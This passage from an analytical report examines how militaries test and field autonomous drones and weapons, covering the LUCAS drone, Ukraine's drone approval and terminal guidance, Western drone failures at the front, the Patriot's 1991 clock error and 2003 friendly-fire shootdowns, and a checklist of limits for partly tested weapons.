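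Counting from the date of the order makes the program look faster than it was. SpektreWorks already made a target drone, the FLM 136, which imitated the Shahed so that air defense crews could practice against it. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* considers LUCAS most likely an armed version of that drone. The US had also obtained, years earlier, the damaged Shahed that engineers copied. So the airframe, much like the MRAP, had a history before the rush began. GAO had put proven technology first among the reasons for the MRAP program's success.

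Iran and Russia had also used the Shahed extensively, which shows that the basic design works. The American copy could still be unreliable, since a different engine, fuse or guidance system can fail in its own way. Adding a warhead to a target drone also makes a crash near the launch crew much more dangerous.

Little information about the testing is public. The Army has described trials of LUCAS for the Marine Corps at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Defense-Aerospace's *Marines Test LUCAS Shahed-136-Style One-Way Attack Drones at Yuma* describes range staff working through safety and certification steps before weapons tests could begin there. Central Command had already announced its squadron in the Middle East by then, so troops in one part of the military had the drone while testers were still working on it for another. This overlap does not show that Central Command deployed an untested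 weapon, because the command may have relied on earlier, unpublished tests, and the Marines may have needed their own approvals for a different launcher or warhead.

LUCAS probably also had to pass an easier test than Replicator's. A Shahed normally flies to coordinates entered before launch, and a drone used this way does not have to tell a tank from a bus. LUCAS reportedly has autonomy and swarming features as well, but no public evidence shows that it chose its own targets in Iran. Its quick success is therefore good evidence for buying proven airframes, but weak evidence of how fast a military can safely field software that selects targets or coordinates drones from several makers.

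Combat should eventually provide better evidence than the trials at Yuma, if someone collects it. Stone, Jeans and Roulette reported for Reuters in March 2026 that LUCAS had been fielded rapidly, when fielding typically takes years. The Jerusalem Post quoted Central Command's announcement that the drones were "delivering American-made retribution". Central Command does not appear to have published how many drones it launched, how many reached their targets or what the others hit.

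## Testing drones in combat in Ukraine

Ukraine has made combat results central to how it buys drones. The government has dropped many of the checks that drones once had to pass before reaching the front, and it relies heavily on soldiers to find out which models work. Combat has exposed many faults quickly, but it is much worse at revealing attacks on the wrong target.

### From workshop to front

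A small Ukrainian company that wants to sell the army a first-person-view drone with terminal guidance pays for the early work itself. According to CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, by Kateryna Bondar, the Ukrainian military doesn't get involved until there is a working prototype to try in battlefield conditions.

The company doesn't have to write the guidance software either. It can buy a module, a small computer with software and sometimes a camera, and attach it to the drone. Bondar's earlier CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), describes several. One module, made by The Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100. Another, ZIR, can take several weeks to a month to fit to a new drone model because each model needs manual adjustments.

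The company then applies for codification, the Ministry of Defence's approval for supplying a model to the armed forces. In late 2022 Oleksii Reznikov, then the defense minister, said that approving one or two drones could once take up to two years, according to Egypt Independent's *Ukraine’s army says its drone approval process has been streamlined*. In its advice to manufacturers, *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*, the ministry now promises to finish codification within 10 days if the paperwork is complete.

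The government removed more steps from the codification process on March 2, 2026, according to *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, a summary by the law firm Sayenko Kharenko. The ministry lists the changes in *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*.

| Step | Before the reforms | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the military needs the drone | The state buyer had to confirm a requirement | Not needed |
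| Approve the technical specifications | The state buyer | The manufacturer, which then registers them |
| Codify the drone | Up to two years for one or two models | Within 10 days if the paperwork is complete |
| Check quality before purchase | Extra state oversight | The manufacturer's own certificate is enough |

The government has not published similar times for purchase and delivery, so codification is the only step where outsiders can measure the saving.

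Ukraine's Ministry of Defence tells manufacturers that a commission still reviews each application and recommends whether to codify the model. A successful model gets a NATO stock code, which only identifies the product. The manufacturer now writes the specification for its drone and certifies that the drone meets it. American rules restrict manufacturers much more, limiting how far their employees can take part in an operational test.

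Military units can then buy the drone directly, along with parts such as motors and batteries, according to UNN's *Government simplified the procedure for purchasing drones and EW for the front*. A unit that gets a bad batch can buy from another manufacturer. Ukraine has more than 500 drone manufacturers, up from seven when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

This competition gives companies a good reason to prevent mission failures but much less reason to prevent attacks on the wrong target, because a company won't lose orders over a mistake that nobody notices or reports.

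### Feedback and shared data

Crews often report faults straight to the manufacturer. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a crew near Pokrovsk that flies the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing. The crew has a support chat with Helsing, and its commander was expecting company representatives to come and investigate several faults. The unit's senior sergeant said Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, also did badly at first. The company responded to the soldiers' complaints, and the HF-1 has since hit more than half of its targets in the area.

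Foreign companies can get similar feedback through Brave1, a state-backed organization that invests in Ukrainian military technology and helps the armed forces buy it. Brave1 announced a program called Test in Ukraine in July 2025, as Desmarais (2025) reported in *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine*. A company sends its product and gives some training online, then Ukrainian forces try the product and write a report, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine invites foreign arms manufacturers to test their weapons*. Some 45 foreign companies had applied within a month, according to Defensemirror.com's *Some 45 Foreign Firms Apply To Test Weapons in Ukraine* (2025).

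The program doesn't let the manufacturer's engineers operate the weapon, which makes the results more believable than those of a sales demonstration. But soldiers who have had only a short online course may fail even with a good weapon, so a bad report doesn't necessarily mean the weapon is at fault.

Ukraine also lets companies train software on footage from the war. According to Bondar, a Ministry of Defence team called Avengers gathers drone video and gets volunteers and companies to label the objects in it under common rules. A vetted manufacturer can ask for footage that resembles what its own drone would see, such as footage from the same altitude or type of camera, and train its software inside the ministry's protected system.

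The team keeps a separate set of images for measuring how often the software is wrong, including tanks in different colors, tanks hidden in bushes and tanks under anti-drone nets. In March 2026 Ukraine began giving allies controlled access to its combat data, according to *Ukraine Military Situation Report* (Kasapoglu, 2026).

### Why the designs keep changing

Drone makers have to work quickly largely because of jamming. A jammer broadcasts a powerful signal on the frequencies a drone uses and drowns out the pilot's commands or the GPS signal. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 meters, and use larger ones to cover wide areas. Ukraine's jammers also frequently interfere with its own drones. If a manufacturer moves its drone to a new frequency, the enemy can start jamming that one as well, so a drone that worked last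 month may not work now.

There are few firm figures for how long a drone design stays effective. Bondar says an adversary can copy hardware within weeks, though copying it doesn't necessarily make it useless. A study by the Australian Army Research Centre, which draws on interviews from 2024 to 2026, also describes faster cycles of adaptation.

If a design works for three months before the enemy adapts, a 10-day approval uses up about a ninth of that time, while a two-year approval takes eight times as long as the design lasts. A slow, thorough test may therefore produce excellent evidence about a drone that no longer works. This is a strong argument for testing quickly and repeatedly, but a weaker one for letting manufacturers certify their own products, because an independent team could check a drone's reaction to civilian vehicles in a few days, and the enemy's jammers wouldn't make most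 of those results out of date.

### How terminal guidance answers jamming

Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut off the pilot. Bondar describes VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems. The pilot enters a code before the mission and flies the drone toward the target using its camera. A display shows how badly jammers are disrupting the signal. If the connection starts to fail, the pilot can switch on a mode that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

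Once the pilot finds and locks on to a target, software flies the drone the rest of the way. In The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm follows the target as it moves and another controls the drone. A neural network keeps adjusting its outline of the target. If the video link still works, a VGI-9 pilot can make small corrections, such as aiming at a weaker part of a tank.

The software can often lock on before the drone comes within the jammer's range. Bondar says recognition software now works in combat from an average of about 1 kilometer away, well outside a 300-meter jamming radius. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers those last 300 meters in about 11 seconds and no longer needs a pilot to do so.

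The software also avoids the delay in the video signal, which can be two to three seconds. In that time a truck traveling at 50 kilometers an hour moves 28 to 42 meters, so a pilot may be steering toward a spot the truck has already left.

Wide-area jamming can still cut a drone's link to its pilot before the pilot has chosen a target, and a drone that relies on its camera may lose the target in fog or smoke.

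### Hit rates with and without guidance

Bondar reports that terminal guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that units often need just one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a unit needs an average of about eight drones to get one hit at a hit rate of 12 percent, and between one and two at 75 percent.

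Her study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so these figures are estimates from people involved in the war, not results from a controlled trial. Some of those people were also selling drones. A "hit" means the drone landed within a reasonable radius of the target, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

The comparison probably overstates how much the software helps the best pilots. Operators told Bondar that missions with cheap drones typically have a success rate of only 10 to 15 percent, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. For those pilots, terminal guidance would only roughly double the hit rate. That's still a large improvement, and soldiers can learn to use the software in a day or less.

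Hit rates also depend on which drones people count. Suppose 100 drones take off, 50 get close enough for the pilot to lock on, and 38 of those hit. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a 76 percent hit rate after lock-on, even though only 38 percent of the drones the unit launched hit their targets.

Sources differ on whether these drones can hit moving targets. Manufacturers told Bondar that VGI-9 can hit vehicles traveling at up to 80 kilometers an hour, and ZIR at up to 64. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Terminal guidance still very likely gives a large advantage, because it removes two well-understood causes of failure, lost links and delayed video.

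### How much autonomy Ukraine uses now

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted such guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The estimate doesn't show how many guided drones reached the front.

People still choose or confirm most targets. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes military AI in Ukraine as "still mainly human-in-the-loop". The HX-2 is one of the more autonomous drones in regular use. Its software can find a target by itself, but the pilot has to confirm it before the drone continues alone. The crew's commander told DW that the software still can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed.

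Ukraine's experience is mostly with semi-autonomous weapons, so it provides a good deal of evidence about whether software can reach a target that a person has chosen, but much less about whether software can be trusted to choose targets.

### Western drones that struggled in Ukraine

Several Western companies sent drones to Ukraine that had satisfied buyers or testers at home but failed against Russian jamming. The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces expected to face little or no jamming. The X2 used fixed frequencies, and Russian jammers cut its communications. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024, and its next drone, the X10D, can resist jamming and navigate without GPS.

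#### Anduril's Ghost and Altius

Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that the first model frustrated Ukrainian soldiers and struggled with Russian jamming. A person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flights.

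Anduril replied that everyone had trouble with jamming at the start of the war, and that the updated Ghost X, delivered in December 2023, had fixed the problems. A Ghost X later spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany. The company blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had repaired.

Anduril's Altius drone is a weaker example of misleading peacetime tests, because it also failed tests in the United States. Anduril sent about 100 to Ukraine in 2023. In November 2025, two crashed during US Air Force tests in Florida, one after falling 8,000 feet.

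Anduril called such crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said that Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. Britain's defense ministry said that Ukraine's navy was satisfied with a later delivery. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril acknowledged both drones had struggled early in the war, when intense jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. Anduril also said of its testing in general that "we do fail … a lot", which The Wall Street Journal used as a headline in November 2025.

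Anduril is right that a company should expect to crash drones in tests. But Altius drones had already been in Ukraine for two years when two of them crashed in tests in Florida, so using them at the front had not removed the need for such tests.

#### Helsing's HX-2

The HX-2 has the most striking difference between results at home and at the front. Chomsky reports in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* that Helsing said the drone's hit rates were close to 100 percent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Fiorenza reported in *Ukraine conflict* that in July 2025 the company expected to finish qualifying the drone for use in Ukraine within weeks.

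Then Bloomberg obtained an internal German presentation from that November. According to Espreso's summary of Bloomberg's report, only 25 percent of HX-2s launched successfully in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. Sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult. The drones were also supposed to have terminal guidance, midcourse guidance and visual target acquisition, but Helsing had not installed all three. Germany's defense ministry said its leadership had not reviewed or approved the presentation, according to Particle.news' *Ukraine Reportedly Pauses Orders for Helsing HX-2 Drone*.

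A Ukrainian document reported by the newspaper WELT recorded hits by German HX-2 drones in 5 of 14 cases. Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* says most causes of the misses were unrelated to Russian air defenses. The video was unstable, and the camera had no zoom, so crews had to fly the drone dangerously close to a target to identify it. Officials and company representatives said the figure came from an earlier configuration, according to Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine*.

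Helsing rejected several of Bloomberg's conclusions, including the claim that the HX-2 often failed at takeoff. The company called the hit rate of the first flights "encouraging", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). Helsing also said that more than six Ukrainian units wanted the drone and that the unit that was testing it had asked for over 1,000 more.

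Later reports describe better but uneven results. When DW's reporter watched a launch in 2026, the motor failed to start at first, and the crew then abandoned the flight because of cloud. The crew hit a truck on its next mission. In an exercise in Lithuania that spring, the HX-2 hit 15 of 17 targets under jamming, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. Soldiers in Ukraine's 59th Brigade said about 80 percent of the drones they launched hit their targets, but they said this in a video from state-owned media, which Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* describes.

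By October, an industry source was saying that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions and wanted more of the drones (Rozouvan, 2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*).

Bad luck can't explain the early results. If the drone hit 90 percent of its targets at the front, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 attempts would be about one in a million. Either conditions at the front were much harder than on the test ranges or the drones were in worse condition than those tested elsewhere, and probably both. Nobody has published results for the same version both at the front and on a test range, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered.

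The HX-2 passed German live-fire trials in November 2026, but the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rate (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). The trials covered the final approach and the warhead, whereas many of the faults reported from Ukraine occurred earlier, when crews launched the drone and searched for a target. The German military still has to finish qualifying the HX-2 and plans to start equipping its brigade in Lithuania in 2027. According to Defence24, the German contracts are tied to strict performance targets, which should give the buyer some protection if the trials were too easy.

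#### Bringing the front's conditions to the test range

These cases are good evidence that peacetime tests can mislead, but mostly when those tests are unrealistic. Chris Bonzagni, a former program manager at the Defense Innovation Unit, says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Drone Tactics Are Rewriting US Military Strategy in Real Time* that most American test sites don't come close to matching conditions in Ukraine. A catapult that won't launch the drone is a fault testers should find long before a crew takes it to the front.

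Another American company, Shield AI, tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone at a range and then in combat in 2024. The drone first had to fly at a range in Ukraine with seven powerful jammers running. Ukrainian forces then sent it 95 kilometers into contested territory, where it found a Russian air defense battery and passed on the coordinates for a rocket strike. One successful mission is weak evidence of the V-BAT's reliability, but starting at the range was sensible because the company could find out whether jamming would defeat the drone without putting a mission at risk.

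### What combat can't show

Crews notice most mission failures quickly, but collecting this information puts them at risk. While preparing the HX-2, the soldiers DW visited kept glancing at a detector that tracked Russian drones overhead. A failed launch is more dangerous there than in Germany because the crew has to stay in the open and try again.

Combat results also come from selected missions. The same crew chose its day carefully based on wind, rain and cloud, and blamed the weather when its first flight failed. A test team can wait for fog and deliberately fly in conditions that commanders would avoid.

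Attack drones can also leave little evidence of how they performed, because they destroy themselves in a successful strike and may disappear without a trace if they fail. The HX-2 crew could confirm its hit on the truck because a reconnaissance drone filmed it. Without that footage, a unit might see only the last frames before the attack drone's video stopped, and jamming can remove even those. As a result, there is often the least evidence about the flights in which software had the most control.

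A unit can underestimate its error rate if it counts only the attacks it can observe. In a hypothetical example, software steers 100 drones on their final approach. Observers see the end of 60 attacks, one of which hits the wrong target, so the unit reports an error rate of 1.7 percent. Jamming hides the other 40. If four of those also hit the wrong target, the true rate is 5 percent, three times as high. Flying more missions would not correct the figure if jamming kept hiding the same kinds of flights.

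Mistakes can also get into the training data. If a drone hits a civilian truck and someone labels the video as a strike on a military one, developers may train the next version to repeat the error. ZIR's software recognizes civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. That could help a drone avoid civilians, or help it attack soldiers traveling in civilian vehicles. Someone labeling aerial footage of a burning minivan may not be able to tell which of them were inside.

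There is little public evidence about harm to friendly forces or civilians from autonomous functions in Ukraine. Published hit rates don't include what the drones that missed their targets struck instead. A report that a drone killed a civilian usually can't show whether a pilot or the software was steering just before impact, or whether a person had chosen the wrong target. Ukraine's armed forces told Reuters that the effectiveness of weapons is restricted information under state secrecy laws. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that autonomous functions rarely cause such harm.

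Because a person still confirms most targets, more combat of the present kind would reveal only part of how the software chooses them. A military could learn more by having the software select a target on each mission without being able to attack it, then comparing its selections with what people later confirm was there. Someone would still have to check the cases in which the pilot and the software made the same mistake.

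Combat results don't necessarily apply to another war, or even to a later stage of the same one. Bondar describes how the Avengers team first trained its software to spot Russian columns, using footage from fixed cameras beside Ukrainian roads. When Russian forces retreated from the north in 2022, they stopped moving freely along those roads in most areas, and the footage and the software became less useful. The team had to start working with drone video, in which vehicles appeared at different sizes and angles.

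An American commander preparing for a war over Taiwan would face a much bigger change. Ukraine's experience could help that commander choose a guidance module that keeps working under jamming. But most targets in Ukraine's footage are land vehicles, so testers would still need trials at sea to find out whether the software can tell a landing ship from a ferry.

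## Limiting what a partly tested weapon may do

Suppose a commander needs a drone before testers know whether its software can tell a landing ship from a ferry. The commander could send it only into waters that ferries have stopped using. The software might still confuse the two, but the drone would rarely encounter a ferry.

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons supports this approach by telling combatant commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with their testing and their operators' training. Commanders should therefore keep a drone out of cities if it has never been tested in one. Officials can set several kinds of limits, but combat tends to weaken all of them.

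| Measure | Untested risk it covers | How it can fail in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on place | Surroundings testers never tried | Front lines and civilians move; jamming misleads the drone about its position |
| Limit on time | Old information about targets; faults that grow as the system runs | Crews keep the weapon running because the threat has not ended |
| Limit on target type | Objects the software has trouble recognizing | The enemy switches to civilian trucks, and commanders add trucks to the list |
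| Limit on mode | Software choosing targets by itself | Crews switch the mode on when attacks come too fast for people |
| Human approval of each attack | Wrong choices by the software | Tired or trusting operators approve everything; jamming cuts the link |
| Special training | Situations in which a person has to step in | Units shorten courses and move experienced operators to other jobs |
| Automatic shutdown | Faults the weapon can detect in itself | Crews disable it after false alarms, or it stops the weapon when they need it |
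| Fault reporting | Faults nobody predicted | Crews are too busy to report, and attack drones destroy the evidence |
| Recall or disabling of a version | Faults found after delivery | The order or the repair arrives late, and the unit has no replacement |

A limit on target type can fail because it depends on software that testers have not finished testing. If a drone may attack only tanks, a bus has no protection when the software labels it as a tank. A rule against attacking within two kilometers of a town protects a bus in the town even if the software mislabels it, as long as the drone determines its own position correctly.

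Short time limits shrink the area a moving target could be in. A truck driving at 50 kilometers an hour can get almost 17 kilometers away in 20 minutes but less than 2 kilometers away in two minutes, so the area that might contain it is 100 times smaller with the shorter limit. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended has to break off or contact the operator for instructions. A jammed drone can't contact its operator, so testers should at least check that it breaks off when it loses its link.

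One limit is to require a person to approve every attack, as Ukrainian crews flying the HX-2 must. This prevents mistaken attacks only when the operator notices the software's errors. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. An operator who catches 80 percent of the errors lets 10 through. One who is exhausted, or who has learned that the software is nearly always right, might catch 20 percent and let 40 through. Both operators have followed the rule, so testers need to measure how many errors real crews catch, preferably at the end of a long shift.

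### The Patriot's clock error in 1991

The Patriot is a US Army air defense system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the Army designed it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and to run for only a few hours in one place. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries stayed in fixed positions and defended for the first time against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about 3,750 miles an hour.

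The system's clock counted tenths of a second. To predict a Scud's next position, the computer converted that count into seconds, but its 24-bit registers could not hold the exact value of one tenth, just as 0.333 is not exactly one third. GAO's figures imply an error of about 95 billionths of a second per count. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

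This was enough to make the radar look in the wrong place. Once the radar detects a possible Scud, the system calculates a "range gate", the area of sky where the missile should appear next, and filters out everything outside it. Israeli data showed that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Army officials said the Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the system would fail after about:

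8 hours × (50 ÷ 20) = 20 hours

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift according to GAO | Shift at 3,750 miles an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 meters | 46 meters |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 meters | 115 meters |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 meters | 575 meters |

The clock errors are consistent with one another, but GAO's distances imply a missile flying at about 4,500 miles an hour, which doesn't match the speed GAO gives for a Scud. The conclusion is the same at either speed, because after 100 hours the gate had shifted five times the distance at which the Patriot would lose the Scud.

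The Army had two weeks' notice of the problem:

- **February 11:** The Patriot project office in Alabama received the Israeli data.
- **February 16:** The office released software that corrected the error.
- **February 21:** It told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. The message did not say how long was too long.
- **February 25:** A Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, which was protecting the air base there, had been running for over 100 hours and did not fire.
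- **February 26:** The corrected software reached Dhahran.

The office produced the correction in five days, and delivering it to Dhahran took another ten. Army officials blamed the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

A limit on how long the system could run without a restart could have served as a stopgap for those ten days. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. A restart every eight hours would have taken a battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes a day. Installing new software required a shutdown of one to two hours.

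The project office had the numbers it needed to calculate the 20-hour limit, but nobody there did. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual. They could have asked other crews how long they ran their batteries, but instead presumed that none would run them long enough to lose a target. Alpha Battery must have started its run by February 21, the day the office sent its warning.

American units also collected little of the data that could have revealed the error. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. That fear was reasonable while Scuds were arriving, but the decision left the Army dependent on data from the Israelis, who did use recorders.

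A restart might not have saved the soldiers, because a Patriot can track a Scud and still miss it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Army air defense systems, points to the controversy over how well the Patriot performed against Scuds in that war. But the battery never fired, so it had no chance of hitting the Scud. GAO reported that after the war the Army ran an endurance test to look for other problems with long running times.

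### The friendly aircraft of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the Patriot's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, still judged the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one.

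Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the war, so the Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. To show an error rate that low with 90 percent confidence, testers would need about 47,000 flights without an error, more than the coalition made during the war. The error rate is much higher as a share of the Patriots' engagements, because there were so few enemy missiles to shoot at. Two of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft.

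Testing could not have ruled out every such mistake, but the military had already seen one of the causes in training. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that these failures had never led to a thorough repair.

#### A written limit on automatic mode

The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to authorize each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and one object is easier to mistake for another.

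When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. The Army kept the mode in the system in case a war required it. Units needed it in 1991 because people could not handle every step of an engagement against a Scud in time. Crews reported several close calls with friendly aircraft that year, but the apparent success against Scuds persuaded the Army to trust automatic mode.

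Hawley warned about this kind of reliance on automation in a 1992 paper and urged Army developers to be cautious. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. The Defense Science Board found that by 2003 the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack much better than the 2003 war, which involved nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights.

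#### How each aircraft came to be hit

The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules of engagement allowed Patriot units to defend themselves against such missiles, so the crew had permission to fire. The rule limited what the Patriot could shoot at, but it relied on the software's classification, which was wrong.

Commanders then set a new limit by having units keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. Later, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. A tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only meant to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order had the same effect as an order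 to fire. The interceptor flew toward the false track, and its own seeker found the F/A-18.

The standby rule was sensible, but nobody seems to have thought it through. A limit changes how a weapon works, so it needs a test too, even if a crew only rehearses the order in a simulator with a false track on the screen.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) gives a similar example from the Navy, which initially blamed the crew when the USS John McCain hit a tanker in 2017 and 10 sailors died. Later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. Hawley's view is more useful for preventing another accident, because a new director under the same rules could easily have given the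 same order.

#### Why supervision failed

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He also worried about their "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

People are bad at watching a machine that almost never makes a mistake and then taking over in seconds when it does. Patriot training made this harder. The Army's board criticized it for emphasizing "rote drills" over critical thinking, so crews had little practice in recognizing when the system was wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. If he is right, officials who substitute human approval for a missing test should give that approval little weight until crews have been trained to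 recognize the system's mistakes.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, imposed a much stricter limit that barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that the Patriots had to stop.

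The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also proposed safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. This limit on where the weapon could fire would not depend on crews making a perfect decision in a few seconds.

The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not substantially longer and that operators still changed jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

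### Pressure on limits in 2026

A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would make several of these measures law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill would require autonomous weapons to have a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe for returning to manual control, and records of how the software selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Such a repository might have made it harder for the Army to ignore the close calls of 1991. The bill's prospects were uncertain that summer, and the House version was less specific.

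The White House had meanwhile given the Pentagon 90 days to update its own directive. As the deadline arrived, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece, argued for hardcoding human control into weapons instead of relying on definitions. The Patriot's history supports building limits in, because written guidance against automatic mode did not last through the system's first war. But a permanent lock could leave a crew unable to defend against a mass missile attack, which Hawley accepts can require automatic operation. A reasonable compromise would be a lock that only a senior commander can open, for a fixed time and with a record of who opened it.

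Some companies set limits of their own. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its AI models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. A presidential memorandum in June then ordered agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The government understandably doesn't want a supplier deciding what troops may do in a war. But a developer may know better than anyone where its software is unreliable, so a military that rejects the developer's limits has to be ready to set its own.

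Senior officials can also discourage limits without abolishing them. Vincent reported that Pete Hegseth's November memo on counter-drone weapons said protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". The memo is about approvals, but it may also make officers hesitate to restrict a system that has already arrived.

The Pentagon's manager for unmanned systems can already halt deliveries of a faulty drone, but recalling it is harder. Units that have the drone would need an order to stop using the faulty version, a way to check which version they have, and a substitute.

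### A checklist for fielding with conditions

An official who approves a partly tested weapon should be able to confirm each of these points:

- **Each limit gives a number and an action.** "Restart every eight hours" would have been useful at Dhahran. "Very long run times" was not.
- **Someone has asked units how they use the weapon.** The Patriot project office assumed that crews would not run their batteries for days.
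- **At least one limit works even if the software misidentifies a target.** The self-defense rule did not protect the Tornado, because the software had labeled it a missile.
- **Crews can't casually switch on a mode that testers have not cleared.** The Army's 1984 guidance discouraged automatic mode but left it available.
- **Crews have rehearsed the limits in every mode they will use.** Nobody had made sure that "ready" would not mean "fire" before the F/A-18 was hit.
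- **Operators have practiced with cases in which the software is wrong.** Patriot crews had mostly practiced procedures.
- **One office receives reports of faults and near misses, and has to act on them.** Exercises had repeatedly exposed the friend-or-foe system's failures before 2003.
- **Units have a temporary limit to follow until a repair arrives.** The corrected Patriot software took ten days to reach Dhahran.
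- **The unit has another way to protect itself if commanders restrict the weapon.** After the second shootdown, Patriot crews could not count on getting permission in time to stop a missile.

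## Keeping an independent check on the tests

An official who has promised to deliver a drone by August has a strong reason to decide that it meets conditions like these. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) explains how this can happen even when everyone is honest. Program managers answer for cost, schedule and performance. When development runs late, cutting or postponing a test is an easy way to catch up, and it puts off bad results that might lead others to question the program. The program usually pays for its own operational tests, which come near the end, when development money is short. If production has already started, a fault found then means retrofitting weapons as well as changing the design.

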